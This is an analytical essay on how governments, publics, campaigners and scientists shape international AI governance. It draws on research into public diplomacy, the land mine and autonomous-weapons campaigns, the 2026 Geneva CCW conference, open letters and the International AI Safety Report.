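The administration has also given other governments reason to fear penalties. Kraus describes a February 2025 order in which Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign measures that harm American companies, such as taxes on digital services. Kraus thinks this may make foreign leaders more hesitant to promote AI policies that the administration dislikes. The Guardian reported that month, citing unnamed Labour sources, that British ministers had delayed their AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. If the report is right, the change in American policy affected Britain's own legislation as well as its willingness to sign international texts.

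Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Two years later it had not introduced a bill. Ministers have said that existing regulators should handle most uses of AI, and that they want to consult before legislating and avoid holding back growth. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, so it can be criticized for asking the world to take frontier risk seriously and then not legislating on it. But the texts Britain promoted never required a law, and other countries' AI institutes still work with Britain's. No government is known to have refused a British request because Britain had not introduced the bill.

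The EU has delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The European Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. It also wanted to reduce the burden on European firms. Critics see the delay as a retreat. In August 2025, before the Commission proposed it, Kraus had already pointed to other signs of retreat, including the Commission's withdrawal of a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI and the Swedish prime minister's call to pause the Act's rollout.

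But the EU delayed the part of the AI Act that is less relevant to AI safety and kept its rules for the most capable models in force. The delay might still convince countries considering a similar law that Europe found the Act too burdensome, but there is little evidence that it has. South Korea let its own AI law take effect in January 2026, two months after the Commission proposed the delay. It had already planned not to impose fines for at least a year, so it is hard to attribute either decision to the EU.

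China's binding rules on civilian AI do more to protect its government from unwelcome speech than to protect other countries from dangerous models. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public AI services that could influence opinion. This supports China's claim that it takes testing seriously, but the assessments deal largely with political content, and the rules do not cover research or models that companies use only internally. China's national framework on AI safety, first published in 2024, does address the risks that people could lose control of AI or use it to help make weapons, but the framework is voluntary.

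The gap is harder to judge for military AI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese delegate in A Coruña, Li Chijiang, called for weapons to remain under human control and said China would not enter an AI arms race. According to Grantland and colleagues, Chinese military engineers are training AI to coordinate swarms of drones, and a state-owned company has shown an autonomous combat vehicle. A human could still control such weapons, and outsiders cannot tell how advanced they are.

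China gave no reason in its official statement for refusing to sign in A Coruña. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state newspaper Beijing Daily, wrote that China found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would lock in the West's lead. The second objection resembles what China says elsewhere, but the article is a journalist's account and does not bind the government.

China does not seem to have lost supporters over its domestic record. It offers training to the members of its AI cooperation organisation and asks for no limits in return, so they have little reason to ask whether China tests its own models for dangerous capabilities. A government would have strong reason to ask if China wanted it to restrain its own developers, but so far China has made that request only of the United States.

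## Reaching foreign publics

A government that wants another government's support can also use public diplomacy to win over that country's citizens. This approach depends on three steps. First, a message or a leader's visit has to improve the citizens' opinion of the sponsoring government. That opinion then has to change what their own government can do without losing support at home. Finally, their government has to back the sponsor's proposal. The evidence is better for the first step than for the other two.

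### Nye's warning about propaganda

Joseph Nye thought that a country attracts others mainly through its culture, political values and foreign policies. Film studios, universities and charities outside government create much of this appeal, and a government that tries to direct them may make them less attractive. In *What China and Russia Don't Get About Soft Power* (2013), Nye argued that people have more information than they can attend to, so they favour sources they find credible, and they seldom find government propaganda credible.

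If he is right, a government could build more support for an AI testing rule by letting its institute publish unflattering results about domestic models than by paying for a film about responsible AI. His argument implies that official messages don't convince the people who see them and that few people pay attention to them. Researchers have since tested both claims.

### What a leader's visit achieves

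Some of the best evidence on the first link comes from visits by foreign leaders that happened to take place during Gallup polls. The polling company regularly asks people in many countries whether they approve of the job performance of other countries' leaders. *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush, 2021) examines 86 visits that overlapped with this polling between 2008 and 2018, made to 38 host countries by 15 leaders from nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Germany and India. It compares people interviewed in the five days before a visit began with people interviewed in the five days after, 32,456 in all. Leaders are unlikely to have planned their trips around Gallup's schedule, so the two groups should differ only in whether the visit had happened yet.

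Approval of the visiting leader rose by 2.3 percentage points and disapproval fell by 1.4. For comparison, foreign approval of a leader typically moves by about 5.5 points over a year. The gain lasted up to about 20 days, although other events may have affected the later interviews.

The gain seems to depend on news coverage. Approval rose by 3 points after visits for which Goldsmith and colleagues found reports of public events, but did not change after the 17 visits for which they found none. Leaders in their first year in office gained about 4 points, roughly twice as much as leaders who had served more than five years.

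The advantage of new leaders fits poorly with the idea that attraction rests on a reputation earned over time. Goldsmith and Horiuchi had concluded from earlier research on American visits, described in the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Global Public Opinion, US Foreign Policy and Public Diplomacy*, that success depends on whether foreigners find American leaders credible. The two findings are compatible if people abroad give a new leader the benefit of the doubt and withdraw it later.

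These results don't show that a visit wins support for a policy, because people who warm to a visiting leader may not know what the leader proposed. They also provide little evidence about AI summits, because the study excluded trips in which the leader attended only a multilateral meeting. When the researchers also excluded visits that combined such a meeting with talks between the two leaders, the estimated gain rose slightly, to 2.7 points. They had expected this, since many leaders share the press coverage at a large gathering. A sponsor that wants to reach a particular country's public would therefore probably do better to send its leader there than to have the two leaders meet at a summit.

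### Whether official videos persuade

*Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2022) is the strongest challenge to Nye's view of propaganda. It reports an experiment in 19 countries on six continents, using real videos from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, and from a US State Department platform. The researchers randomly assigned 6,276 people to watch two Chinese videos, two American videos, one of each, or, as a control, videos about nature, according to *Can China Sell the "China Model" to a Global Audience?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre.

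In the control group, 16% preferred China's political system to the American one, compared with 54% of those who had watched the Chinese videos. The American videos raised support for the American system by only 8 points. The journal version, *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), describes the effect of the Chinese messages more mildly, as moving the average respondent from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one.

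The Chinese videos worked mainly by convincing viewers that China's government delivers growth and stability and responds to its citizens. They did much less to convince them that China was democratic. This is consistent with part of Nye's theory, because the videos advertised something that many people find attractive in itself. But the videos' success contradicts the idea that an official source makes a message unpersuasive.

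The American and Chinese videos persuaded similar shares of the people who didn't already agree with them, though the Chinese videos changed more minds overall. In the control group, 84% already preferred the American system, so the American videos could persuade only the remaining 16%, and they persuaded about half of them. The Chinese videos persuaded about 45% of the people who would otherwise have preferred the American system. But in the group that saw one video from each side, support for the Chinese system rose by 6 points, so the Chinese message still had an edge.

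That last result also shows how much a rival's message can reduce a campaign's effect. Two Chinese videos produced a gain of 38 points, compared with 6 for one Chinese video shown alongside an American one. Part of the difference may come from watching one Chinese video instead of two. Still, a government promoting an AI agreement that another power opposes should expect a gain closer to the smaller figure.

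The effect may also be smaller outside an experiment. Many participants knew little about China, and people with little information are easier to persuade. *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023) reports that 43% of the control group thought China had a democratic political system. Africans and Latin Americans ended up more favourable to China than Europeans and North Americans did. Participants also gave their opinions just after watching, so the experiment cannot show how long the change lasted. Mazzocco calls for research on long-term effects.

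The participants also had to watch, whereas CGTN normally has to compete for viewers. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier study, cites research by Egami and colleagues that found that few people choose to watch Chinese state media, that those who do already like China, and that the people it would persuade most are the least likely to watch.

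In a new experiment, Incerti and colleagues built a copy of the TikTok app and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained videos from Chinese state media, some contained videos by influencers who portray China favourably, and others had only unrelated entertainment. Four-fifths of the participants could skip videos. The researchers had predicted that both kinds of Chinese content would improve opinions of China. The influencers' videos did, but the state media videos made opinions worse. Participants watched both kinds for about the same length of time, so a lack of attention cannot explain the difference.

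This supports Nye's point about credibility, at least for an American audience that was already wary of China. The videos differed in content as well as messenger, and the most effective ones generally showed how advanced China's economy is. Many influencers make such videos for their own profit, which the researchers put at a median of $400 to $800 a month. A government that secretly hired people like them to promote an AI agreement would risk looking worse than an honest broadcaster if anyone found out.

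### From opinion to policy

The later links are harder to test because researchers cannot randomly assign opinions to whole countries. *In Search of Soft Power* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi, 2012) compared 58 countries using surveys from June 2002 to May 2003, which asked people whether American foreign policy had a positive or negative effect on their own country. It tested whether the positive share minus the negative share in each country predicted three government decisions in 2003.

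The decisions differed in salience, or how much the public cared about them. Goldsmith and Horiuchi expected public opinion to matter most on salient issues, because a leader who defies the public on an obscure issue is unlikely to suffer politically. They measured salience by counting newspaper articles published outside the United States. The Iraq war generated about ten times as many articles as the International Criminal Court and usually more than twenty times as many as the UN General Assembly.

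| Decision in 2003 | Salience | 29 countries with the least favourable opinion | 29 countries with the most favourable opinion | Estimate with other causes held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending troops to Iraq | High | 21% | 55% | From 0.2% to 64.1% |
| Shielding Americans from the International Criminal Court | Low | 10% | 31% | From 0.8% to 5.6% |
| Voting with the United States on important UN resolutions | Lowest | 52% | 51% | From 47.5% to 55.8% |

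The last column shows the estimated change when a country's opinion moves from one standard deviation below average to one above, a swing of 53 points. The controls include alliances, aid, trade, income and democracy.

The pattern fits the salience argument, but the estimate for Iraq is too large to take literally. Only 22 of the 58 countries sent troops, and a model with 11 control variables can easily exaggerate an effect in so small a sample. The raw gap between 21% and 55% is a safer guide to the effect's size, although it doesn't control for other causes. One of the surveys also took place after the invasion, when Britain, Australia and Poland had already sent forces. Goldsmith and Horiuchi ran their models without that survey as one of several checks, and report that their findings are robust.

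Combining this study with the one on visits gives a rough estimate of how much a leader's visit changes the host country's votes. A visit improves the leader's net approval by about 3.7 points, roughly 7% of the 53-point swing. If the effect is proportional, the host country would vote with the visitor's country about half a percentage point more often, or one extra vote in roughly 170. The gain in approval would also fade in about three weeks. The estimate is uncertain because the two studies asked people different questions, but the effect could still be small even if the estimate is off by a wide margin.

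### Attraction or shared interests?

Critics can explain much of this without attraction. Albanians were grateful to the United States for its part in the Kosovo war, and their government also needed American protection. Estonians had reason to fear Russia, which could make the public like American policy and the government want to please Washington. In such countries, opinion and policy move together because both follow from the country's situation. This resembles the selection effect in research on treaties, and controlling for alliances and aid removes only part of it.

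The effects of soft power are also hard to test. Nye observed that American music and films had become more popular in Britain, France and Germany over twenty years while support for American policies there had fallen. Goldsmith and Horiuchi ask whether this confirms his theory or contradicts it. Nye wrote that the effect of attraction on policy "has to be judged in particular cases", but they object that he never explained how. The international relations scholars Keohane and Katzenstein found no effect of anti-American views on a range of diplomatic issues. To measure support for the Iraq war, they used the US government's own list of its supporters. Goldsmith and Horiuchi reply that the list included countries that sent no troops, and apparently some that had not agreed to be on it.

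The best reply to the critics comes from cases where interests stayed the same or pointed the other way. A country's interests hardly change in the few days between Gallup interviews, so they cannot explain why approval rises after a visit. Approval still rose by 1.9 points when Goldsmith and colleagues excluded every visit that came with aid, a business deal or a threat. Military strength helped the visiting country little unless it was vastly stronger than its host.

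Turkey is the most telling case for the later links. In early 2003, its leaders wanted to support the invasion of Iraq and expected $26 billion in return for letting the United States use Turkish bases. But 66% of Turks thought American foreign policy harmed their country, and members of parliament received hundreds of text messages a day urging them to vote against the war. On 1 March parliament refused to let the United States use the bases. Bulgaria's leaders were just as keen to support the invasion, because they hoped to join NATO, and their parliament agreed by 165 votes to none. About 15% of Bulgarians saw American policy as good for them, compared with 14% of Turks, but only 28% saw it as harmful. A sponsor may therefore not need to be admired abroad if it can avoid making people hostile.

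The Turkish case is not decisive, because the public opposed the war itself as well as the country asking for help. Governments can also defy public opinion. Spain and the Netherlands sent troops even though their citizens held some of the least favourable views in the study, and Spain's next government withdrew its forces in 2004. The case for attraction therefore rests on strong evidence that a visit affects opinion, moderate evidence that opinion affects highly visible decisions, and weak evidence that it affects obscure ones.

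### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate the use of AI effectively. Its report, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), gives the result for the median country, the one in the middle of the ranking.

| Regulator | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
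| China | 27% | 60% |

The EU's lead comes partly from people outside it. The median share who trusted the EU to regulate AI was 54% in the nine member states surveyed and 48% in the other countries. People trusted their own governments about as much as they trusted the EU, with a median of 55% in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Indians had the most confidence in their government and Greeks the least.

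Trust varied widely between countries around these medians. Majorities in India, Israel, Kenya and Nigeria trusted the United States, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. People in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were more likely to trust China than the United States, according to The National (2025). If both reports are right, many Kenyans and Nigerians trust both powers, so neither has to discredit the other to win support there. IT-Online reports that young adults in 19 countries trusted China more than older adults did. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their own government on AI.

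These answers probably reflect what people think of each power in general more than what they know about its AI rules. Few respondents are likely to have read the AI Act, and in many countries people who viewed the EU favourably were also more likely to trust it on AI. The same was true of the United States and China. The EU's advantage is therefore useful for any proposal it sponsors, but a quarrel over trade or migration could erode it.

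The figures are also getting old. Pew did the interviews outside the United States between January and April 2025, before the EU proposed delaying parts of its AI Act and the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 still relied on the figures, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*.

Again, this trust matters more to a sponsor when the issue is salient. A committee vote on an AI resolution in New York resembles the UN votes of 2003, which few people followed and on which public opinion had little effect. Ratifying a treaty or letting foreign inspectors into a country's data centres would attract much more attention, and a public that distrusts the sponsor could block either, as Turkey's did. The EU can therefore gain more than China from publicity about its proposals. A serious AI accident would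 make AI more salient, which could help a trusted sponsor and hurt a distrusted one.

### Does the sponsor's name matter?

Pew's question doesn't measure whether people would reject an AI agreement because of who proposed it. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same agreement under different sponsors' names. In the 1980s, the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for both superpowers to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% thought it was at least fair to the United States, compared with 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

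A later experiment in Japan suggests that a message's content can matter more than the name attached to it. In *Has Trump Damaged the U.S. Image Abroad?* (2020), Agadjanian and Horiuchi varied both the source of an American policy message and the policy it proposed. Attributing a message to Trump made Japanese respondents think less of the United States, but whether the policy was cooperative made a bigger difference. However, Japan is an American ally, while the pedestrians in the earlier experiment were judging an enemy's offer. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be closer to the pedestrians' situation.

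Ross's team also told some pedestrians that the arms plan came from unnamed policy analysts, and 80% of those pedestrians found it acceptable. A distrusted government could therefore lose less support if someone else, such as a neutral host or independent scientists, presented its idea.

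## Civil society and scientists as advocates

Scientists and civil society groups (organisations outside government and business) have helped win support for many treaties. They usually act for their own reasons, so a sponsor can't count on them to argue for exactly what it wants.

### What a ministry lacks

Evidence from a government that wants a treaty can look self-serving. In the early 1990s, surgeons for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published studies of the land mine injuries they treated. The ICRC takes no side in wars, so defence ministries could not easily dismiss the findings as enemy propaganda.

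Campaigners can also reach voters whom a foreign minister cannot. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, is a coalition of more than 300 organisations, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Its members can lobby their own parliaments in their own languages and criticise governments by name. Austria has led the UN resolutions on these weapons, but its diplomats have to be more careful because they need American cooperation on other matters.

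Campaigners can criticise the sponsor too. During the land mine negotiations they demanded a treaty with no exceptions, reservations or loopholes, and pressed friendly governments to hold to that. This is inconvenient for a sponsor, but it makes the campaigners' approval more credible to other governments, because the campaigners are known to condemn weak texts.

These advantages seem to bring trust but little power. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, surveyed and interviewed experts on AI governance. The experts considered academics and civil society the most trustworthy participants and companies the least, but thought academics and civil society lacked the means to shape decisions.

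### The boomerang pattern

*Activists Beyond Borders* (Keck and Sikkink, 1998) explains how groups with little power at home can still move their government. When a government ignores or represses its critics, they send information to allies abroad, who use it to lobby their own governments and international organisations. Those governments and organisations then put pressure on the first government. Keck and Sikkink call this the boomerang pattern because the critics' demand goes abroad and comes back with more force.

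Argentina is one of their main cases. After the coup of 1976, the military abducted and killed thousands of people, and the courts gave their families no answers. Relatives and local human rights groups passed testimony to Amnesty International and other organisations abroad, which took it to the US Congress and European governments. The United States cut military aid, and in 1978 it held up export financing until Argentina's rulers agreed to let the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights investigate. Disappearances had fallen sharply by the time the commission arrived in 1979.

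Foreign pressure may not have been the only cause, since the military had already destroyed most of the armed opposition by then. But that does not explain why the government admitted investigators it had previously kept out.

For the pattern to work, critics must be able to get information out, a foreign government must be willing to act on it, and the target government must want something that others can withhold. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. American campaigners can lobby Congress directly, so they need foreign allies less, and few foreign governments can withhold anything that would change American policy. In China, a law in force since 2017 puts foreign non-governmental organisations under police supervision, which makes even first contact difficult. The pattern should work better on a middle power that wants investment or good relations with its neighbours.

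### How the land mine campaign left the consensus forum

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. At the time, governments dealt with mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 the members agreed to tighten the treaty's rules on mines but not to ban the weapons, because several military powers wanted to keep them.

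Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa that October. On the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. The invitation surprised even friendly governments. It set a deadline and moved the talks to a forum that states joined only if they accepted the aim of a ban. Austria wrote the first drafts, and campaigners took part in the meetings.

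At the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997, delegations could make decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before the main duties took effect. The other delegations refused, and the United States withdrew. More than 120 governments signed the treaty in December, and it took effect in March 1999.

The campaigners and their allies got a complete ban by leaving the CCW. Treaty members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The campaign also began publishing a yearly report, the *Landmine Monitor*, which records use, stockpiles and casualties in member and non-member states. Its count of people killed or injured fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The treaty is only part of the reason, since some wars had also ended and mine clearance was better funded.

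States outside the Mine Ban Treaty changed their conduct too. But the United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and has barely used them since 1991, and the treaty was only adopted in 1997, so it cannot have caused this restraint.

Leaving the forum had drawbacks that became clearer later. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the ban. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which is a member. Recorded casualties passed 6,000 that year. The ban held for a quarter of a century before it began to lose members. Five gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, all citing the threat from Russia, which was at war nearby.

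### Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of campaigning

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if a person chooses each target.

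Stop Killer Robots has demanded binding rules since 2013. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC takes a similar position and would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or that are designed or used to attack people.

Governments took up autonomous weapons in the CCW, the forum that the land mine campaigners had left. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Few of the states pressing hardest for a treaty make advanced weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous* lists fourteen governments behind a 2023 draft protocol, including Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and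 Sierra Leone.

Outside experts had some influence on the wording. Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that in September 2025 delegations debated language the ICRC had drafted on the functions that make a weapon autonomous. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in January 2026 the Dutch chair of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) went through his latest changes with civil society groups and other observers. The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contained the elements of a possible international agreement and left open whether it would be binding.

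Meanwhile, supporters had taken the issue to the General Assembly, where no single state can block a text. Its First Committee votes on disarmament texts each autumn, before the full Assembly does.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly | American vote | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | For | A UN report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | For | Consultations in New York |
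| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Completion of the Geneva experts' work, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Expected in December | Against | Negotiations on an instrument |

The latest committee vote took place on 29 October 2026, Excélsior reports, and 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’ as world shifts towards autonomous*.

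Three years of campaigning therefore added no supporters at the committee stage. Campaigners can reply that the 2026 text asked for much more than the 2023 text, which asked for little beyond a report. India voted against the 2023 text and is not among the five opponents now. But the United States, which did not vote against the 2023 text, is now one of the five, and its position matters more to any rule on advanced weapons.

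### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

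That is far fewer than 163. Some UN members don't belong to the CCW, and the October resolution was also less demanding. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", which a government could support without accepting that the instrument should be binding.

The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding text, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a treaty within one year. Russia objected to the EU's speaking rights and blocked the conference's formal opening. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said the conference never adopted its agenda and met informally all week (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

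After talks through the final night, the members told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Rauf says that the word "negotiate" was dropped and that Russia insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". The group may recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), but any member can block that recommendation.

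Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", Africanews reported. Earlier mandates give some support to both views. In 2021 the members told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations (2022). In 2023 they asked for "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. The new mandate is the first to ask for the instrument itself. But five years of work under the earlier mandates produced no rule, and the consensus requirement has not changed.

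### Why the main producers stayed out

ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles to negotiations on autonomous weapons, and says they objected chiefly to a binding result. A ban would require little of most of the 163 states, because they have no such weapons to give up, while the producers would have to abandon something they expect to need. Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones against Ukraine, whose own arms industry wants to build autonomous swarms. Governments that sympathise with Ukraine may therefore also hesitate to support a ban.

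Campaigners can make it embarrassing for a government to stay outside a rule, which raises $p$, the penalty for refusing, in the joining condition $b + t + p \ge c$. But embarrassment matters little to a government that thinks its soldiers' lives or its borders are at stake. The boomerang pattern also works poorly here, because no ally of the campaign controls anything that Russia or the United States badly wants.

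A producer would also have trouble knowing whether its rivals were complying. Inspectors could count stockpiles of land mines, but two drones may look identical even if only one waits for an operator's approval, because the difference can be a software setting. Anews notes that public information often does not establish how far humans took part in a particular attack.

China's position is less clear. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted in Excélsior, says that China favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". This stance lets China avoid both the blame for blocking a treaty and the duty of accepting one. The American and Russian vetoes make this easy, because China doesn't have to show what it would do if those two countries agreed.

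Supporters of a treaty could again take negotiations outside the CCW, as Norway did in 2007 when it began the Oslo Process, which produced a ban on cluster munitions the next year. Rauf thinks a similar move depends on whether the next two years produce results and whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to change forum.

A treaty negotiated elsewhere could do some good even without the countries that produce autonomous weapons. These weapons are fairly cheap to make, and the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could get them. Members could refuse to make, buy or export them, and could prosecute people who do. Armies and rebels in poorer countries did much of the harm with land mines, and many of those countries joined the ban. A few advanced militaries are developing autonomous weapons, however, so a treaty without their countries would leave out much more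 of the problem than the land mine ban did.

### Public letters about frontier AI

Britain is the clearest case of a government changing course after a public letter. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a policy paper that concentrated on helping AI firms innovate. On 30 May hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later Sunak announced what became the Bletchley Park summit.

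However, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, before the statement appeared, and all three signed it. He may have changed his mind because of what they told him in private, or because his own advisers were already worried. The statement made a summit on catastrophic risk easier to defend in public but did not cause it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours that AI must never be allowed, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without human approval. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people. Two days later the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

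With a month left before the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement. The closest is the American and Chinese promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Biden and Xi made it in 2024, ten months before the Call. Trump's understanding with Xi in Shenzhen covers military decisions, and neither government has linked it to the campaign.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Unlike most campaigners, these employees may know what unreleased models can do. They also risk their careers by speaking, which makes their warning more credible. The American government, which regulates most of the leading companies, did not visibly change its policy, and in September Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails.

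Governments don't have to answer a letter, whereas the Geneva conference at least obliged the United States and Russia to state their objections and accept some text. The Red Lines signatories have set governments a deadline, but no official body has to report on whether governments meet it.

### When Chinese and Western scientists talk

Scientists from rival countries can discuss dangers that their governments won't yet discuss officially. The usual model is the Pugwash Conferences. New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) recounts that 22 scientists from ten countries met at the first conference, in 1957, to discuss nuclear weapons.

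The best evidence that such meetings can change a government's position comes from missile defence. In the 1960s, American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that defences against missiles would lead both sides to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected this argument when he met President Johnson in 1967. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. *Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999) uses Soviet sources to trace how scientists carried the argument to officials. Other historians give more weight to the systems' cost and to Soviet fear of American technology.

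The closest AI equivalent is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met in Britain in October 2023 and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada and Andrew Yao from China, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest award. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

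The Chinese government is the most likely to have listened. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, and a national framework published that September mentions loss of control. Xi had praised Yao's work in a public letter that June. But the main evidence of influence is the timing, and Chinese officials were discussing control of AI before the dialogues began. To show influence as convincingly as Evangelista does, a historian would need records of who briefed whom.

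No comparable change followed in Washington. The dialogues may still be useful there if American and Chinese officials begin to exchange testing methods in their talks, since scientists on both sides have already discussed which behaviours to test for.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Bengio became its chair. About 100 experts work on the report. A panel nominated by some thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD comments on drafts, but the writers keep control of the content. They do not recommend policies. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

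The report gives researchers and officials a shared set of terms. Ebner and colleagues, for example, draw on it for their definition of catastrophic risk and their categories of danger. A negotiator who cites it can say that nominees from China, the United States and many other countries reviewed the same text. This helps somewhat with the kind of disputes over evidence that delayed agreement on other treaties.

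The International AI Safety Report has not moved governments towards commitments so far. Its full editions came out shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits, but neither summit's declaration contained a commitment on catastrophic risk. *Time* magazine reported that the United States had declined to back the second edition after supporting the first.

It may have made the UN's own scientific panel easier to imagine by showing that scientists nominated by rival governments could work together, though no government has said so publicly.

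### How independent are they?

In China, the state organises much of the public discussion of AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris summit in 2025, brings together universities and research institutes and presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. Foreigners learn less from its support for Chinese policy than they would from an independent critic's support. But scientists whom officials trust can carry messages to them that an outsider could not. Soviet members of Pugwash, for example, needed their government's approval to travel, and were valuable partly because of that connection to it.

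Democratic governments pay for advocacy too. Several of them fund the *Landmine Monitor*, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides support staff for Bengio's report. Such work can still be independent if the funder cannot edit the findings. Readers can check for independence by looking for findings that the funder would dislike.

Company money raises the same problem. In 2017 New America, the think tank that recommends Pugwash as a model, parted with a team that had praised an EU fine on Google. Google and its then executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, had been major donors to New America, which denied that the donations influenced the decision. The largest private funder of AI safety research and advocacy, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. A rival government could use this to discredit Coefficient Giving's grantees, though the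 connection does not prove that they favour Anthropic.

Companies also advocate for safety themselves. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that powerful AI models should need a licence. A month later *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to loosen parts of its AI Act. A company can consistently want one kind of rule and oppose another, but a government that heard only Altman's testimony would have misjudged what OpenAI wanted.

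Bayer (2025, *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*) would give companies a formal role in a new international body, because they lobby anyway and a formal role would let others see their lobbying. Ebner and colleagues suggest hearing from the engineers who build the models rather than from companies' policy staff. Either approach would give governments better information, though the engineers also work for the companies and may own shares in them.

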